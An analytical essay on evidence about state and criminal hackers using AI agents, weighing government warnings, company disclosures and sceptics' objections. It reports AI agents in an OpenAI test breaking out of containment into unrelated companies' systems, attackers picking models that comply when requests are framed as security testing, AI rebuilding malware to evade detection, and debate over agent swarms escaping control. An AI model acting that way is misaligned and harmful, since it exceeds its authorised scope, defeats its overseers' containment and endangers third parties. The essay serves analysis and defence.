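Government agencies have recently begun to report some of the same changes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier judged it "highly likely" that AI tools for breaking into networks would spread to a wider range of state and non-state hackers. In the NCSC's 24 November warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

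The officials blamed frameworks that combine a model with hacking tools, much as GTG-1002's did, but that anyone can download. These frameworks were designed for testing an organisation's defences with its permission. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency credited them with "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. According to Johnson, the effects on victims ranged from outages to hackers gaining control of systems. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The warning therefore gives official support to the argument about labour, but not to the idea that AI has produced new methods of breaking in.

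The warning does not separate governments from criminals, and American evidence on Artex, the framework that worried the NCSC most, does so only partly. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reported on 13 November that both criminals and nation-states were using it. The summary of the alert, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), refers more vaguely to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". It highlights two campaigns and ties neither to a government. One was a financially motivated attack on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

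The FBI found that some intrusions with Artex went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours. It also found that the attackers mostly ran Artex with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which are cheap and rarely refuse when the user describes the work as security testing. Attacks run on those models would not appear in American AI companies' logs. CrowdStrike, a security company that investigates break-ins, has a wider view, and its analyst Eric Loui said in November that it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Johnson reported that in one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. In the remarks quoted, Loui did not say how many of the groups work for governments.

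The FBI went further on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), where it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The bureau called Artex one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and said such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October.

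When British officials single out a state, they are mostly warning about future attacks. The NCSC said on 3 November that the UK should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC thought AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient.

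For now, the downloadable frameworks suit thieves better than spies. Martin reported that they make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that developers might prioritize stealth in future versions.

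## The case that the threat is overstated, and where the two sides differ

Sceptics mostly accept that state hackers use AI, but they doubt that it has made much difference so far and distrust the companies that supply most of the evidence. This argument developed after Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the Chinese group that used Claude against about 30 organisations.

### What critics said about the Anthropic report

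Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their malware. Security companies usually publish these when they expose a hacking campaign, so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that as actionable intelligence "there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported a hacking specialist known as djnn complaining that Anthropic did not name the hackers' tools, say what they stole or explain how a defender might spot an AI agent. The report does mention user credentials and system configurations among the stolen data, but it could have been more open. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators when it reported that hackers with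 suspected links to China were using AI.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. That helps those defenders but leaves everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, praised Anthropic for coming forward but asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Her request goes further than Beaumont's because indicators can confirm that an attack happened without showing what AI contributed.

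Anthropic was more forthcoming in its September 2026 report, which names the malware of the Russian group it calls GTG-20006 and has a section for indicators of compromise. Microsoft had already described in July how the group attacked hotel wifi users. So outsiders can check more of the Russian case than of the Chinese one, although the evidence of what AI did still comes from Anthropic's logs.

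Beaumont also complained that the hackers used familiar tools, which security products can already detect. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," he wrote, as quoted by the education company DeepLearning.AI in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Anthropic had conceded that the tools were ordinary but argued that the danger lay in how the framework coordinated them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed. He called the attacks themselves "trivial" but found the largely autonomous coordination frightening, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

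Beaumont was right about novelty. In November 2026, British officials were still finding no new kinds of weakness behind AI-assisted attacks. His point about detection looks weaker now, because the Russian group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it.

The hackers' results were modest too, with only a handful of confirmed intrusions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought this made Anthropic's account more believable, though he suspected the company had overstated Claude's autonomy. A low success rate suggests that AI is a weak hacking tool only if human hackers would have done better against the same targets, and neither side has made that comparison. The Russian group's thefts from at least eight organisations make it harder to argue that AI-run campaigns mostly fail.

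Some commentators suggested that Anthropic had a commercial motive for disclosing misuse. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that lobby for them. LeCun thought Anthropic wanted to regulate open models out of existence, though he had an interest of his own, since Meta released open models. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* suggested more simply that disclosing misuse can make a company look trustworthy, although vague disclosures can backfire.

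The critics had some reason to be suspicious. The Stack noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had to back away from a claim about how well a Claude model could find complex flaws, after a researcher pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both a bug and its fix.

Anthropic's report does not answer the charge about motives, but it explains that the company keeps releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities. That December Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told a House hearing that "the proof of concept is there". He asked for faster safety testing of models and a ban on selling high-performance chips to China, according to CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*. So the company used the case to argue for policy. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that Anthropic did, and the suspicion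 is weaker now that the NCSC and the FBI, which have no models to sell, report similar changes.

### OpenAI's less alarming findings

OpenAI has much the same commercial motives as Anthropic, yet its disclosures mostly support the sceptics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before the GTG-1002 report, describes Chinese-speaking hackers whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and fix their malware. OpenAI considered them technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed encrypting their traffic in detail but then used a simple key that never changed. As far as OpenAI could tell from the requests, ChatGPT gave them "incremental efficiency" but no new offensive capabilities.

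OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes even more basic uses, but it is weak evidence about hacking because its cases are scams, influence campaigns and a possible attempt to recruit sources, with no break-ins. In the recruitment case, people whose accounts probably originated in China looked up US federal offices and drafted emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations. They also asked for beginner's instructions for installing face-swapping software. OpenAI called their use of the model "not technically sophisticated" and found no sign that anyone had replied.

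Another case in the February report supports both sides. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Status reports that the user later edited with ChatGPT suggested the campaign went ahead anyway. They described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An organisation that size could evidently manage without OpenAI, which suggests ChatGPT would have added little. But the status reports also described AI models running on the operators' own systems, where OpenAI couldn't see how they were used.

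The security writer Bruce Schneier had expected this. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) called such disclosures a "brief window" because he expected attackers to be running models locally within a year. He was partly right. Artex's users mostly chose Chinese models, but many other hackers stayed with Claude and ChatGPT. If an American company reports only routine uses of AI by state hackers, that may be all they use it for, or the more capable ones may have switched to other models.

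*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that AI speeds up existing methods without changing them. One of its examples is LAMEHUG, the Russian malware that queried an AI model from inside victims' networks. CrowdStrike found that this did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. CSIS thinks Russia and China have mostly used AI to refine abilities they already had. It expects the largest gains to go to groups with moderate resources, including North Korea's, which know enough to check a model's work but lack the staff to operate at scale.

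### How big an advance Mythos was

The officials in Sakellariadis's April and May stories were responding to Mythos, which some sceptics thought Anthropic had also oversold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, two skills often conflated in the debate.

On exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Critics had objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI found that some of them had used results from an earlier version of Mythos, and that others had relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

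The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may reflect much more searching as well as better models. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, a number the maintainers considered low. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

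Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in searching for flaws was that it left people less to check, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Epoch rejected the view that the concern was just hype, since wide access to such a model would force defenders to patch much faster. The review supports the sceptics on half of Anthropic's claim, but offers no evidence on whether any foreign government has used a model this strong.

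### What models can do and what states have done

In 2025 many researchers doubted that an AI agent could carry an attack through several stages without a person's help. Researchers interviewed by Ars Technica, The Guardian and others said agents could not yet do so, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools. Albert Ziegler of XBOW said part of the reason is that an agent loses important context over a long task until "the agent itself breaks", and that agents working together often lock one another out or undo one another's work.

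Later models have weakened this doubt more than any other. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "significant improvement" in simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that its ability to attack well-defended systems remained unproven.

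In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents found and exploited numerous zero-days and entered the systems of companies that had no part in the test, even though OpenAI had tried to contain them, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The incident shows that AI agents can break into real companies, but it is not evidence that a government has used them this way, because no government directed the attack and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI kept for internal use. A state-linked group would have to obtain a comparable model and then either run it privately or keep its maker from noticing.

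A month later, Taiwan announced a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack, possibly by state hackers. It suspected hackers linked to China, but that link has so far not been confirmed. Dream, an Israeli AI company, claimed that AI agents had handled the operation from reconnaissance to data theft before turning to the government's IT suppliers. If Dream is right, the attack was close to what the sceptics had thought impossible.

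In another case reported in 2026, a person still carried out the decisive steps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had DeepSeek's model pick targets, look for tools and start attacks on its own. But the confirmed damage came from exploits that the hacker carried out by hand. Unit 42's summary does not tie him to a government.

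The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents led to predictions of disaster, which several security professionals disputed in September. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, who wants companies to monitor their agents, limit what they may do and watch for odd behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, said this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, added that the best models run only on data-centre machines, so they could not copy themselves and run elsewhere.

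These are good arguments about agents that escape their owners, but they do less to answer the worry about state hackers. A spy agency can rent a data centre, and it will not put Hartman's limits on an agent it wants to use for attacks. The sceptics' faith in ordinary defences, which the NCSC shares, is still relevant to state hackers, but it depends on organisations using those defences. Daniel Card, another critic of the Anthropic report, complained that most organisations can't get their staff to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about.

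### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of the work hard to believe because people had to correct the model's mistakes. Live Science reported that most experts thought it hardly mattered whether the true share was 50 or 90 percent, since even partial automation makes spying cheaper. But the share matters a great deal for judging how much AI helps hackers, as does what the percentage measures.

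In an example with invented numbers, a break-in has ten steps and takes a skilled hacker 100 hours, and AI takes over nine of the steps. If those nine used to take 90 hours, the hacker has ten hours of work left and can carry out ten break-ins in the time one used to take. If they took only 50 hours, because the last step is the hard one, 50 hours remain and output only doubles. AI has automated 90 percent of the steps in both cases. In general, if AI removes a share *p* of the hours, output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*).

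Ten hours spent checking the model's work would cut the tenfold increase in output to fivefold. Mitrokotsa argued that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar savings. If scripts alone would have cut the job from 100 hours to 20, an AI that cuts it to ten has only doubled output.

Anthropic's full report also put the human share of the GTG-1002 campaign at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". If effort means hours, each operator produced five to ten times as much, and the upper end matches Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have needed about ten people. If it means requests, the figure is a poor guide to hours saved, since a thousand requests might replace a week of someone's work or a script that runs in a minute.

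These figures leave out the work of building the framework. That work is substantial for one campaign but adds little to each if spread over a hundred, and hackers can now download ready-made frameworks. The sceptics' argument on this point was also stronger in 2025 than it is now.

There are better measurements of AI's effect on single steps of an attack. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. That is a large effect, although not every click leads to a break-in. CSIS also cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. This is much weaker evidence that AI helps attackers, because the count would rise as more hackers adopted AI even if it did nothing for them.

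Anthropic now judges how much AI helps hackers by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, which is more informative than the share of the work done by AI. It still has to estimate what the same hackers would have done without AI. There is a strong case that AI saves hackers substantial labour, but nobody has reliably measured how much it saves a state-linked group.

### Whether outsiders can check who did it

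A security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese state hackers needed Anthropic's Claude if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their place she would have built something in-house, where no American company was watching. She concluded that they "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington what they could do.

Tom Uren, who writes the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*, thought the campaign looked like a research project on how to use AI for spying (*AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, 2025). He thought the choice of model hardly mattered for that purpose, and he would expect open-source tools. His explanation fits the facts at least as well as Saade's and doesn't assume that the hackers wanted publicity.

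A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. Outsiders cannot properly test Anthropic's attribution because some of the evidence is secret.

One claim in OpenAI's October 2025 report is easier to check. The Chinese-speaking hackers' activity overlapped with that of groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described publicly, and at least one of the hackers had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an address also used for phishing. In another case, the activity of Korean-speaking users matched what researchers knew of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them.

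AI may make hackers harder to identify. It can improve their English, and CSIS warns that it also gives different groups' code the same patterns and makes their working hours less regular. Doubts about attribution have therefore held up better in 2026 than most other doubts, and they apply to the sceptics' explanations as much as to Anthropic's.

### Whether speed helps a spy who wants to stay hidden

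Uren accepted that AI made hacking faster but argued that only some governments would tolerate its mistakes. A group that steals company secrets wherever it can find them doesn't mind if Claude ruins one break-in, because there are plenty of other targets. An intelligence service that wants one particular leader's secrets can't take that risk. "There's only one Vladimir Putin," he wrote. In the short term, he expected China and North Korea, which hack broadly and accept high risks, to adopt automated campaigns, and Western agencies to use AI more as an assistant.

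The GTG-1002 campaign supports his point about the risk. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, so the heavy use of AI that made the campaign productive also helped expose it.

The Russian case complicates Uren's argument because the hackers used AI for stealth as well as speed. Besides disguising its malware, the group used automated browsers to link its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts, and turned off read receipts so that victims would not notice it copying their conversations. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, which is closer to the patient, selective spying that Uren thought automation would suit badly.

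His objection still holds for live break-ins, where an agent may set off an alarm by trying a password it has invented. It is weaker for supporting work, such as preparing servers, testing malware against security products and sorting stolen mail, where the hackers can correct a mistake before any victim sees it. The best test would be how long the victims took to notice the Russian group, but Anthropic was poorly placed to know this.
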